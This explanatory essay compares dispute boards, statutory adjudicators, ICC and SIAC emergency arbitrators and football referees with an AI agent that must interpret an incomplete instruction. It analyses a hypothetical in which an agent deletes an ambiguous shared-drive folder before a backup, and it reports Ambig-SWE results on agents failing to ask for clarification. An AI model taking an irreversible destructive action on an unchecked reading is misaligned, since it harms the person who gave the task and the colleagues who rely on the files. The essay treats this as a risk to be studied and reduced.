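# Dispute boards, referees and emergency arbitrators as models for how AI reads incomplete instructions

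## What quick deciders do, and what an AI does with an incomplete instruction

A gap is a point that a contract, rule or instruction leaves open but that someone must settle before anyone can act. A building contract may fix the price of concrete but have no term covering a week when lorries cannot reach the site. An office manager may ask someone to get rid of "the old files" without specifying how old. Gaps are common because people who draft contracts cannot foresee everything, and people who give instructions rely on the listener to know roughly what they mean.

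Courts are the best-known institution for filling gaps, but they usually work slowly. An AI system that carries out tasks on a computer also has to fill gaps in its instructions, often within seconds. Construction dispute boards, adjudicators, emergency arbitrators and sports officials decide much faster than a trial court does. They make quick rulings, which are decisions made under a short time limit that take effect before anyone has fully examined the question.

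### How a court fills a gap

A court normally deals with a gap in a contract after one party has acted on its own reading and the other has lost money and brought a claim. Both sides hand over documents, call witnesses and argue for their reading. The judge starts from what the words would have meant to a reasonable reader who knew the background when the parties signed. If the words don't cover the situation, an English judge may imply a term, which means treating the contract as if it included a term nobody wrote down. The term must be necessary for the contract to work as a business deal, or so obvious that the parties would have seen no need to write it down; fairness alone is not enough. The judge then gives reasons, and the loser can ask for permission to appeal.

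The UK Supreme Court dealt with a gap of this kind in 2015. Marks & Spencer had paid a quarter's rent in advance and then used its right to end the lease partway through the quarter. The lease had no term on whether the landlord had to refund the rent for the weeks after the tenant left. The trial judge implied a duty to refund, the Court of Appeal reversed him, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal nearly four years after the lease had ended. Both sides got a full hearing and a carefully reasoned answer, and the wait was tolerable for a retailer arguing over money it had already paid.

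Legislators can fill some gaps in advance, so that nobody has to decide each case, if they foresee the kind of gap that will arise. *The Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998*, as first made, supplied payment terms for building contracts whose parties had failed to agree their own. For example, if a contract had no final date for paying a sum, the final date became 17 days after the sum fell due.

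Courts can also move fast. A party who fears harm that money cannot repair may ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court has heard the case fully. In the most urgent cases, a judge may grant one the same day after hearing only one side. Some urgent orders are available only from a court. ICC (2019), a report on the emergency procedure of the International Chamber of Commerce, acknowledges this for orders that affect people outside the contract. The slow model discussed below is therefore a court's full examination of a gap, and a judge hearing an injunction application counts as a quick decider.

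### The dispute board

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes the standard contracts that *The commercial value of Dispute Boards under FIDIC contracts* ranks as the most widely used in international construction. Until 1999, these contracts gave the first ruling on a dispute to the Engineer, a professional whom the employer (the party paying for the works) appoints to administer the contract. This worried contractors because, if the ground turned out harder than the drawings suggested, the person deciding whether they or the employer paid for the extra digging worked for the employer.

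The replacement came from American dam and tunnel projects. Jones (2024), in *Dispute Boards*, traces it to the Boundary Dam project of the 1960s, where the employer and the contractor each named two technical people to a four-person panel that gave non-binding recommendations. The idea suited underground work, where unforeseen ground conditions often caused disputes. A 1974 study of tunnelling contracts proposed panels that would sit for a whole project, and a year later the builders of the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado used one. In 1995 the World Bank published standard documents that allowed disputes to go to a board instead of the Engineer, and it made a three-person board compulsory for projects it financed above 50 million dollars. FIDIC added boards to its own main contracts in 1999. One motive was independence, and another was getting contractors paid promptly,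 which is how *Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Board (DAABs)* (2024), a guide from the construction consultancy HKA, describes the purpose of the 1999 board.

A dispute board normally has one or three members, usually engineers or other construction professionals. Pinsent Masons' *How construction disputes are resolved under the FIDIC Red Book* stresses that the board has only the powers the parties gave it in the contract. Under the 2017 edition of the Red Book, one of FIDIC's main contract forms, the parties appoint the board at the start of the project, by an agreed date or, if there is none, within 28 days after the contractor receives the letter accepting its bid. If they fail to appoint a member, FIDIC chooses one unless they have agreed that someone else will. The members then visit the site regularly and meet the parties, so when a dispute arises they have probably already seen what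 it is about. The parties can also jointly ask for informal advice, which binds neither them nor the board.

A claim still goes first to the Engineer, who now has an express duty to be neutral and, according to the law firm Aceris Law, 42 days to make a determination. A party who disputes the determination can take it to the board. Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions* describes the next steps. The board has 84 days from the referral to give a reasoned decision, unless the parties agree otherwise. Both parties must comply with it promptly. Either may object within 28 days by giving a notice of dissatisfaction, and the parties must then try to settle. Arbitration can begin 28 days after the notice, even if they have not tried to settle.

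The 84-day limit also has an exception. According to *Chern on Dispute Boards*, a board under the 2017 contracts may withhold its decision at the end of the period until a member's overdue invoice is paid.

Twelve weeks is quick compared with a project that runs for years and an arbitration at the end of it. It also leaves time for a site visit, written arguments from both sides and reconsideration of a draft.

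### UK statutory adjudication

A dispute board exists because the parties agreed to have one. In the United Kingdom, the law gives a party to a construction contract the right to a fast decision.

The reason was that builders needed cash. In *Coulson on Construction Adjudication*, the judge Sir Peter Coulson (2015) starts with interim payments, the instalments that keep a builder solvent while the work goes on. After a House of Lords decision in the early 1970s, an employer could often avoid paying an instalment by assembling a cross-claim just strong enough to stop the builder from winning without a trial. A general contractor who went unpaid could be bankrupt within weeks. In the recession of the early 1990s, construction output fell 39 per cent below its 1990 peak. Smaller firms risked insolvency while they waited for a court, as Shahid recounts in the *Law Gazette*, and even a judgment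 in their favour could arrive too late to save them.

In July 1994 Sir Michael Latham, who led a review of the construction industry for the government and several trade bodies, recommended compulsory adjudication. The parties would carry out the decision at once, and any appeal would normally wait until the building was practically complete. Several standard contracts already had adjudication clauses, but Latham wanted to make adjudication the compulsory first step in most construction disputes, which Coulson calls radical.

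Section 108 of the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 lets a party to a construction contract give notice of adjudication at any time, and defines a dispute to include "any difference". The contract must include a timetable aimed at appointing an adjudicator and referring the dispute to them within 7 days of the notice. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The party who referred the dispute can allow up to 14 more days, and both parties can agree to a longer period after the referral. If a contract doesn't meet these requirements, the adjudication rules of the 1998 Scheme replace its own.

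Under those rules, the parties first turn to any person the contract names as adjudicator. Failing that, they ask the nominating body named in the contract to select one, and failing both, they ask any body that offers to select adjudicators. A candidate has two days to accept or decline. The adjudicator may gather evidence by questioning the parties, inspecting the site, running tests and bringing in experts. If one side ignores a request for documents, the adjudicator may continue without them and draw whatever conclusions the failure to respond justifies. The parties must comply with the decision as soon as they receive it, unless the adjudicator sets another time. It binds them until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally settles the dispute.

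Adjudicators include quantity surveyors (specialists in building costs), lawyers, engineers and architects. Nazzini and Kalisz (2022), in *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, counted 1,903 referrals in the year to April 2022 from the nominating bodies that answered their survey. They also asked people involved in adjudication which claims were most common, and 73 per cent picked extensions of time, in which a contractor asks for a later completion date because of a delay. Such a claim usually depends on who caused the delay. Much of an adjudicator's work is therefore deciding disputed facts, and only some of it is gap-filling in the strict sense.

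*Bresco Electrical Services Ltd (In Liquidation) v Michael J Lonsdale (Electrical) Ltd*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2020, shows how differently courts and adjudicators are paced. In 2018 the liquidators of an insolvent electrical contractor took steps to refer a claim for £219,000 to an adjudicator. The other company objected that insolvency law had already cancelled the two firms' debts against each other, leaving nothing to adjudicate. It also argued that adjudication was pointless, since no court would enforce the result until the liquidators had worked out the net balance. A judge accepted both arguments and stopped the adjudication. The Court of Appeal rejected the first argument but accepted the second, so the adjudication remained stopped until the Supreme Court let it go ahead in June 2020. The courts had spent about two years deciding whether a 28-day procedure could start,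 but they were settling a point of law for every insolvent builder in the country, while the adjudicator had one account to work out.

### The ICC emergency arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree in their contract to send disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court. The tribunal is formed only after a dispute arises. Forming it takes time, and meanwhile one party may sell the shares in dispute or cash in a bank guarantee.

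Before 2012, a company with an ICC arbitration clause had two main options in that position. It could wait for the tribunal, by which point the order might be useless, or it could go to a state court and accept the publicity and local procedure it had chosen arbitration to avoid. Since 1990 the ICC had also offered a referee who could act before the arbitration began, but the parties had to opt in and hardly anyone did. Under the 2012 rules, parties to later agreements have the emergency arbitrator unless they opt out. By May 2026, ICC (2026) had counted 287 applications.

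The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 1 June, set out the current procedure. The President of the ICC's Court of Arbitration, which administers cases but does not judge them, appoints the emergency arbitrator, normally within two days of the application. The arbitrator normally sets a timetable within two days of receiving the file and must make an order within 15 days of receiving it, though the President can extend that deadline. Both sides must have a reasonable opportunity to present their case, and the order must be in writing and give reasons.

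An emergency arbitrator has a narrower task than an adjudicator, who might decide that the employer owes the builder a certain sum. The emergency arbitrator leaves the tribunal to decide who is right, and decides only what the parties must or must not do in the meantime. If the applicant doesn't start the arbitration itself within 10 days of the application, the President ends the emergency proceedings, unless the emergency arbitrator allows more time. The tribunal can change or cancel the order and doesn't have to defer to the emergency arbitrator's findings. The emergency arbitrator may not sit on the tribunal.

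### The sports official

Referees and umpires decide in seconds rather than days. A league or tournament organiser appoints them before the match, and the players have no say in the choice. The referee decides what happened and which rule applies after one look, sometimes from a bad angle, and then play continues. In football, the referee's decisions on the facts of play are final as far as the result is concerned, and with narrow exceptions the referee cannot change a decision once play has restarted.

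The referee's role developed a little like the dispute board's. In nineteenth-century organised football, each club supplied an umpire, and a referee off the pitch settled their disagreements. Partisan umpires are poor judges of fouls, and play cannot stop while they argue. In 1891 the referee moved onto the field and took over the decisions.

Football referees must follow the "spirit of the game" as well as the text of the rules, which gives them some guidance in situations the drafters never imagined. But most calls are about simple questions of fact, such as whether a foot touched the ball, and the sport has had decades to write down the awkward cases. Its rulebook is therefore far more complete than the instructions an office worker types to an AI assistant.

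### An agent, a shared drive and two hours

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, not only by answering in text. It might list a folder, send a message or delete a file, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Its information about the situation comes from the instruction, any standing instructions from the company that runs it, and the results of its actions so far. It was usually not present when someone explained what the task was for.

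Suppose an office employee tells an agent at 18:00 to "clear the old project files off the shared drive before the 20:00 backup". The agent lists the drive and finds most of the folders easy to sort, but the instruction may or may not cover one that nobody has changed for 14 months.

The instruction has more than one gap. "Old" could refer to the date of the last change or to projects that have finished. A folder of signed contracts or reference drawings, which people open all the time but never edit, could be old in the first sense and not the second. "Clear off" could mean delete or move to an archive. The employee may have mentioned the backup simply because they want it to be smaller, but its timing also makes a mistaken deletion more serious. A folder that the agent deletes at 18:05 will be missing from the copy made at 20:00, and the agent does not know whether an older copy exists.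 The agent can write to the employee and ask, but the employee may have gone home.

A court could answer this question very well. Suppose the agent deletes the folder, it turns out to hold the only set of drawings, and the dispute ends in a lawsuit. The judge would hear the employee explain what she meant, read the earlier emails about the drive, learn what the office usually did with finished projects, and listen to a lawyer for each reading. The agent has almost none of this information at 18:00, and the court would get it too late to save the folder.

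Quick deciders are a better model for the agent than courts in two respects. They have to decide quickly, and an adjudicator's decision, like the agent's, takes effect well before a better-informed answer is available. But every institution described above, including the referee, puts an independent person between two sides with opposed interests, and the construction and arbitration procedures let both sides argue. The agent has one instruction from one person and nobody to argue that the folder should stay. In that respect it is closer to the FIDIC Engineer, who works for the employer and rules first. An adjudicator also only tells the employer to pay, and the employer still has to make the transfer, whereas an agent that reads "old project files" as covering the folder also deletes it, perhaps a second later.

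## Whether to rule, hold matters as they are, or ask first

An agent that reaches a folder it is unsure about at 18:05 can do more than delete it or leave it alone. It can consider whether it has the authority to decide, and whether it has to decide tonight. It can move the folder somewhere safe, so that it can still be either kept or deleted later. It can also send the employee a question and carry on with the other folders while it waits. People who give quick rulings have similar choices, and some of them work under detailed rules about when to use each one.

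### Authority and urgency

A company that wants an emergency order from the ICC must satisfy two people before anyone considers whether it deserves the order. First, the President of the ICC's Court of Arbitration reads the application without hearing from the other side and checks only whether the emergency procedure is open to these parties. In the procedure's early years, besides the 2012 start date and the right to opt out, the parties had to have signed the arbitration agreement or taken over from someone who had, and they must not have chosen another procedure for getting temporary measures before an arbitration. According to ICC's *Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings* (2019), a task force's study of the first 80 applications, the President finished this check within 24 hours every time.

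The emergency arbitrator comes next and knows more, because the other side can now object. The arbitrator decides whether they have power over these parties and this request. Under the rules the task force studied, they also had to decide whether the applicant needed something that "cannot await the constitution of an arbitral tribunal". An applicant who could safely wait a few weeks for the full tribunal failed this test, however strong its case. Similarly, the Singapore International Arbitration Centre's rules, in force since January 2025, require the applicant to explain in the application itself why the matter can't wait (SIAC, 2024).

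Arguments about these threshold tests came up in 56 of the ICC's first 80 cases and defeated 21 applications in whole or in part. The ICC attributes three of the 21 to the President and 18 to emergency arbitrators, although the same study also describes four cases in which the President rejected all or part of an application. Either way, about a quarter of applicants lost something on a preliminary point. In five cases, the arbitrator found that the request could wait for the tribunal. In two cases, including at least one of those five, the applicant had asked for something that belonged in the final decision. Other applications failed because the contract was too old or a company named in the application had never signed the contract.

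Some of these arguments were about gaps in the contract. One contract required 90 days of negotiation before arbitration, and the emergency arbitrator held that the wait also applied to an emergency application, because the emergency stage was an early part of the arbitration. Another arbitrator went ahead despite a clause requiring 60 days of mediation, reasoning that a wait would deprive the parties of help when they most needed it. Most arbitrators who faced this question took the second view. It is the better reading, since a company that can wait 90 days has little use for an emergency procedure.

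In another case, under a FIDIC contract with a dispute board, the emergency arbitrator declined to act because the board was already in place and could order temporary measures itself. The arbitrator added that a board clause alone would not have been enough reason to decline. Commentators have doubted whether a board should ever block an emergency application, since its members are often engineers with little experience of such orders, and some boards have not yet been formed when the emergency arises. The emergency provisions of ICC (2026) no longer list a rival procedure of this kind among their exclusions. Still, it was sensible for the arbitrator to ask whether someone better placed could rule in time.

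UK statutory adjudication has no urgency test, so a party can use it even if it could wait for a court. This makes sense because Parliament wanted the adjudicator to decide first in every such dispute, whereas an emergency arbitrator stands in for a tribunal that will soon exist.

The agent with the shared drive is closer to the emergency arbitrator, because the employee will be back tomorrow and knows what she meant. The 20:00 deadline makes the job as a whole urgent, but not every folder. Leaving this one folder until morning would probably only make the backup slightly larger. The agent can clear the folders that are plainly old before 20:00 and treat the doubtful one separately.

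The ICC's arbitrators disagreed about how to treat urgency. Some treated it as a threshold test, some as one of the reasons for granting the order, and others considered it twice, briefly at the start and more carefully later. The task force thought the choice would rarely change the result, but it could matter afterwards, because an applicant refused only on the ground that the matter can wait for the tribunal has more room to argue urgency again before the tribunal. An agent can make the same distinction when it reports to the employee. If it says it left a folder because the decision could wait, it leaves that decision to her. If it says it left the folder because the folder isn't old, it suggests that it has already decided.

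### Holding matters as they are

Even a 15-day procedure can be too slow. Suppose a buyer holds a bank guarantee from a contractor and is about to cash it, so the contractor applies for an emergency order to stop this. The ICC sends the buyer a copy of the application, and the buyer can go to the bank the same afternoon. The contractor therefore needs a preliminary order, a short order that lasts while the emergency arbitrator hears both sides about a longer one.

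For years the ICC's rules had no provision on preliminary orders, so emergency arbitrators had to decide for themselves whether to issue them. In one of the first 80 cases, an arbitrator ordered a company, before it had replied to the application, not to draw on a letter of credit during the proceedings. The arbitrator later revoked the order. At least four other applicants asked for such orders and didn't get them.

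The task force could not agree on whether the arbitrator in the letter-of-credit case had the power to issue an order before hearing the other side. Opponents relied on each party's right to a reasonable chance to present its case. They also argued that an arbitrator who has heard only one side may not know that the other has a strong and urgent reason to act. For example, the buyer might need the money the next day to pay a replacement contractor. Supporters replied that the parties had promised to comply with any order the emergency arbitrator made, and that the rules gave the arbitrator wide discretion over procedure. The task force suggested compromises, such as giving the other side a very short deadline to object, or letting the order lapse unless the arbitrator renewed it after a hearing.

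The 2026 ICC rules expressly allow the arbitrator to order a party not to frustrate the purpose of the application. Another party may request this order at any stage, and the arbitrator may decide the request without notice to the other side. If the request arrives with the application, the ICC's staff withhold both from the other side until the arbitrator has decided the request. The ICC says the risk that a party will hide assets or destroy evidence justifies this secrecy. If the arbitrator grants the order, they must immediately give the other parties a reasonable opportunity to respond, and they may then change it.

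SIAC introduced orders without notice a year earlier, with a tighter timetable. The arbitrator must decide the request within 24 hours of being appointed. SIAC's staff then send the order to all parties, and the applicant has 12 hours from that point to give the others all the case papers and everything it communicated to the arbitrator, including at any hearing. It must also certify that it has done this or explain what steps it took. If it does neither, the order expires three days after the arbitrator made it. Otherwise the order expires after 14 days, and the arbitrator must hear the restrained party as early as practicable. SIAC's President can also refuse to let the request proceed without notice. Under the text reproduced in SIAC (2025), the applicant must then notify the other side and continue with an ordinary emergency application.

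The disclosure duty lets the absent party check what the arbitrator heard. The expiry date probably protects that party more, because it works even if the arbitrator is slow or has misjudged the case. The ICC's rules set no such date for preliminary orders. *Beyond The Terms Of Reference* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the rules leave much to the arbitrator after an order without notice, and infers that the ICC will probably choose very experienced people for these cases. *ICC 2026 Rules*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, finds the ICC's balance reasonable but warns that national courts may not enforce preliminary orders.

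SIAC is the only institution so far with a published count of applications under the new kind of rule. SIAC (2026) confirms in its annual report that parties used the procedure in 2025. Mondaq's *SIAC Annual Report 2025* gives the total as four applications, of which SIAC accepted one, while the other three went ahead with notice to the other side. Pinsent Masons describes the accepted application as "granted", but SIAC can accept a request for consideration and the arbitrator can still refuse the order. Four applications are too few to show how often arbitrators make mistakes when they hear only one side, but they suggest that SIAC doesn't let applicants proceed without notice merely because they ask.

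Football officials also delay decisions, but they do so because stopping play can itself do harm. When a defender fouls an attacker who keeps the ball and runs on, the referee can let play continue. If the expected advantage doesn't appear within a few seconds, the referee goes back and gives the free kick. In matches with video review, an assistant referee who thinks an attacker is offside keeps the flag down if the attacker is about to score or has a clear run towards the penalty area. If the attack ends in a goal, the assistant raises the flag and the video official checks the decision. The assistant waits because officials can easily cancel an offside goal but can't recreate a promising attack that a mistaken flag stopped.

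An emergency arbitrator usually keeps matters as they are by stopping a party from acting, while a football official does so by letting play continue. Both are trying to avoid a step that nobody can undo. But delay can also cause harm. In May 2025 the Nottingham Forest striker Taiwo Awoniyi suffered a serious abdominal injury when he hit a goalpost during an attack in which the assistant referee had kept the flag down although a teammate was offside.

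For the agent, the equivalent is moving the folder somewhere anyone can restore it from. This raises fewer fairness problems than a preliminary order, because the agent is mainly restraining itself. But a colleague who needs the drawings at 19:00 will find them gone, so some of SIAC's safeguards are worth copying. The agent should say at once what it moved and where, record why, and set a date by which someone will decide what happens to the folder, so that it doesn't stay there indefinitely by default.

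### Asking before there is a dispute

A dispute board can help before either party has a claim. Suppose a contractor wants to use a different make of drainage pipe and the specification is unclear about whether this is allowed. If the contractor lays the pipe and the Engineer then rejects it, someone has to pay to dig it up. Under the 2017 FIDIC contracts, the contractor and the employer can instead jointly ask the board for its opinion, perhaps during its next site visit, before anyone orders the pipe.

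The parties request the advice jointly and normally both attend the discussion, so neither can privately find out how the board would rule and then build a claim around the answer. The advice doesn't bind the parties or the board, so board members can give it early, on little evidence, and change their minds if the question comes back as a formal dispute with documents and arguments.

Jones considers this early work the main purpose of a board, which he describes as a way of avoiding disputes more than resolving them. The board for Hong Kong's airport, for example, met on site every three months to deal with conflicts before they became entrenched. Seven disputes reached the board, and one went on to arbitration. On the Ertan hydroelectric project in China, the parties were wary of their board at first, but it became more active as they came to trust it.

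These projects did well, but Jones is an advocate of boards and has no matching set of projects without one. Companies willing to pay for a standing board might have settled their differences anyway. He warns, plausibly, that a board the parties use inconsistently can be worse than none. A board that visits every three months can do little to help a contractor who orders the pipe without mentioning it.

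Asking a question takes an agent less effort than a site visit takes a board, and the agent needs nobody else's consent. But the employee has to be available to answer, and the agent has to notice that there is something to ask. There is experimental evidence that agents often don't notice.

### How often AI agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 500 programming problems that users had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each came with tests to check whether the agent had fixed it. The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o, write a shorter version of each report without details such as error messages and code samples. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and either answered the agent's questions from the full report or replied that it didn't have the information.

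The first experiment compared agents given the full report, agents given the short one, and agents given the short one that had to ask the user questions. Every model solved more problems when it asked, up to 74 per cent more than with the short report alone. Some models made much better use of the user's answers than others. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered most of what it had lost, reaching 89 per cent of its success rate with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, reached 54 per cent.

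Unlike the agents in that experiment, those in the next one could choose whether to ask. Each agent received either a full or a short report, with instructions that ranged from a neutral note that it could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking was critical to success. Ideally, an agent would ask about every short report and none of the full ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured the percentage of short reports on which each model failed to ask and the percentage of full reports on which it asked needlessly, as shown in the table.

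| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Asked needlessly, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Most of these models were bad at telling complete reports from incomplete ones. When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, including complete reports. Deepseek asked less, which is hard to explain. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the best in the group at programming. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with stronger encouragement, and it still missed almost one in five incomplete reports.

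The models also asked different kinds of questions when the researchers made them ask. The Claude Sonnet models generally explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen asked six and Deepseek between four and five, and both asked about some details they could have found in the code. Some of Deepseek's questions were so technical that a real user might not have known the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on the same kind of task, measures which missing information most affects success and which questions users can answer, and uses the results to train agents to ask better questions.

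These results have limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The short reports left out more than real users usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to spot. The simulated user answered immediately and never lost patience. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so agents got no credit for asking about gaps they found later. A bad fix in a test environment harms nobody, so the experiment can't show whether agents ask more readily before doing something irreversible, which matters most for the folder.

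In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, even though the experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step. The experienced users seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. The study shows that a deployed agent does ask questions, but we can't identify the gaps it missed by counting those questions. We would also need to know what was missing from the instruction, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did.

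Developers also give their models written guidance on when to ask. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tell them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against those of taking more time or asking for input. They should usually attempt the task and state their assumptions, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise tells Claude to seek clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. On long tasks, however, it asks Claude to avoid losing time by waiting where it reasonably can, for example by making clear, easily reversed choices while it keeps working. It calls for special caution with destructive actions, and says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

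Both companies therefore leave the decision to the model's judgment, guided mainly by the stakes, rather than setting a fixed test like the ICC's. That is reasonable given how varied the instructions are, but the guidance works only if the model detects the ambiguity and can roughly estimate how serious a mistake would be.

### What asking is worth on the shared drive

Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance the employee meant the instruction to cover the folder. Deleting it wrongly does 100 units of harm on an arbitrary scale, and leaving it when she wanted it gone does 10. Moving it to a recoverable store does 1, plus another 2 if someone has to bring it back. Asking does 0.5 because it interrupts her, and there is a 70 per cent chance that she answers before 20:00.

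The expected loss of each choice is its loss in each case multiplied by the chance of that case, added up across the cases. The calculation assumes that an answer from the employee settles the matter correctly, with no further loss.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Leave it | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Move it to the store | 1 + 0.2 × 2 | 1.4 |
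| Ask, and move it if no answer comes | 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.4 | 0.92 |

Deletion is the worst choice even though it is probably what she wanted. The agent would have to be about 91 per cent sure that she wanted it for deleting to be better than leaving, and about 99 per cent sure for it to be better than moving. Most of the improvement comes from using the recoverable store, which cuts the expected loss from 8 to 1.4. Asking reduces it by a further 0.48.

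The value of a question depends on what the agent would do without an answer. Here it would move the folder, with an expected loss of 1.4. A question has a 70 per cent chance of removing that loss, so its value is 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98. If the burden of asking is greater than this, perhaps because the employee is at dinner and has already had six messages, the agent should move the folder and tell her in the morning.

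Without a recoverable store, the agent's best choice if it doesn't ask is to leave the folder, with an expected loss of 8. Asking first, and leaving the folder if she doesn't reply, reduces this to 0.5 + 0.3 × 8, or 2.9. A question is now worth up to 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, so the agent should be willing to ask even if interrupting her is nearly six times as disruptive. It can also improve the odds of a reply, without disrupting her further, by asking as soon as it sees the problem and dealing with that folder last.

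This all assumes that the agent has noticed the gap. An agent that takes "old" to mean "unchanged for a year" and sees no other reading will delete the folder, at an expected loss of 20. Under the neutral instructions in *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 per cent of the short reports. If an agent missed gaps like this one at that rate and asked sensibly about the rest, its average loss would be 0.44 × 20 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 9.3, which is worse than leaving every doubtful folder alone. At the 18 per cent rate that the strongest encouragement produced, the loss would be about 4.4. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from programming problems, but they show how quickly missed gaps can outweigh good decisions about the gaps an agent notices.

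The office could avoid relying on the agent to notice gaps by telling it to move every folder and delete none. The doubtful folder would then carry a loss of 1.4 whether or not the agent noticed a problem. But each plainly old folder would carry a loss of 1, compared with zero if it were deleted. If the agent misses 18 per cent of gaps, the rule would reduce the total loss only if there were fewer than three plainly old folders for each doubtful one. The rule is much easier to justify if the agent can move a hundred folders with one command and about the same effort as moving one.

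## Choosing a reading on thin evidence

Anyone who has to rule quickly needs evidence and a test for choosing between the possible readings, and both vary by institution. A dispute board may know the project well, while an emergency arbitrator probably first learns of it from the file. Of the two, only the board has to decide who is right.

### The evidence each decider has

A standing dispute board gathers much of its evidence before there is a dispute. Under the procedural rules of the 2017 FIDIC contracts, the board must meet the parties or visit the site at least every 140 days, and normally no more often than every 70. Either party can also call the board to the site for a critical event, such as a suspension of the works. In *Dispute Boards: A Different Approach to Dispute Resolution*, construction lawyers Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler describe a typical visit, in which the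 members hear a progress update, inspect problem areas and collect documents from the parties. HKA advises boards to track delays and their causes, defects and plans to fix them, and changes to the works and their likely value.

HKA gives the example of rain leaking into a half-finished building. The employer blames the contractor's workmanship, and the contractor blames the employer's design. If the board's members saw the joints before the contractor covered them, they have evidence that a newcomer can't easily get. Even so, HKA warns that a board never knows the project nearly as well as the parties do.

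Familiarity can also cause problems. Bates and Torres-Fowler point out that a board may already have made up its mind if it gave informal advice on the same issue. They also report the criticism that some engineers on boards may follow their own sense of fairness instead of the contract. This matters most when the contract has a gap, because no clear wording constrains the engineer. Many three-person boards include a lawyer, which should reduce the risk. Bates and Torres-Fowler give no figures on how often engineers depart from the contract in this way.

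An adjudicator usually starts with no knowledge of the project but can investigate it. If the two sides disagree about whether a wall is out of line, the adjudicator can measure it.

An emergency arbitrator works mostly from documents. Each side usually files two written submissions. In the first 80 ICC cases, the parties filed witness statements in 18 and expert reports in 3, and witnesses rarely gave evidence in person. Arbitrators held hearings in 53 cases, 33 of them by telephone. Most hearings were therefore arguments about documents, although one arbitrator spent a full day hearing every witness.

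The ICC study's task force disagreed about whether witness statements belong in such a short procedure. Some members preferred documents from the time of the events, since the arbitrator makes only a first assessment of the case. This seems right, because someone who wrote an email before the dispute began was probably not trying to win it, and a witness statement is hard to test without cross-examination.

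The applicant has an advantage because it chooses when to file and can prepare for weeks, while the other side has a few days to answer. But the other side took part in all 78 cases that the President allowed to proceed, so the arbitrator could hear what the applicant had left out.

A referee has one look at the play, whatever an assistant saw from another position, and a rulebook that already defines what counts as a foul.

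### What an emergency arbitrator asks

The ICC rules that the task force studied gave emergency arbitrators only one test for granting an order, which was urgency. Most arbitrators borrowed criteria that full tribunals use for temporary measures. In at least 49 of the 80 cases, arbitrators expressly followed international arbitration practice instead of one country's law. They chose the criteria that suited the case and did not require every applicant to satisfy all of them.

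| Criterion | What the arbitrator asks | Cases out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely success | Does the applicant have a good enough case on first examination? | At least 31 |
| Irreparable harm | Will waiting cause harm that a later decision can't put right? | 40 |
| Aggravation | Will granting or refusing the order make the dispute worse? | 12 |
| No prejudgment | Does the order leave the real question for the tribunal? | 19 |
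| Proportionality | Would the order prevent more harm than it causes? | At least 16 |

The first criterion protects people from orders based on hopeless claims. In 25 of the 31 cases, the arbitrator asked for a prima facie case, meaning one that looks good enough without full proof. One arbitrator described this as a "reasonable possibility" of success, which could be well below 50 per cent. Another arbitrator found no prima facie case because the issues needed a deeper debate than an urgent procedure allowed. That reasoning is doubtful, since a question can be difficult because both sides have a good case.

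In many national courts, irreparable harm means harm that money can't compensate. Emergency arbitrators accepted serious or substantial harm instead in at least 21 of the 40 cases where they considered irreparable harm. A company can put a price on nearly any loss, so the strict definition would exclude most commercial applicants. It would also overlook the effect of delay, since damages awarded three years later won't restore a contractor's business if it went bankrupt while waiting.

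The risk of aggravating the dispute was enough on its own in only one case. The applicant faced no irreparable harm, but the arbitrator granted the order because the dispute would otherwise have worsened and the order would not irreparably harm the other side.

The rule against prejudgment stops an applicant from using the emergency procedure to get early what it wants from the final decision. In a case at the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, a company asked an emergency arbitrator to order deliveries under a distribution agreement. The arbitrator refused because the deliveries would have left a later tribunal little or nothing to decide.

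Proportionality requires the arbitrator to consider the balance of harm by comparing the harm of wrongly granting the order with the harm of wrongly refusing it. One ICC arbitrator compared each side's chances of recovering its losses later if the decision went against it. A Stockholm arbitrator noted that an order whose burden outweighs its benefit can sometimes be redesigned rather than refused. For example, an arbitrator could stop a company from selling the one machine in dispute instead of freezing all its equipment.

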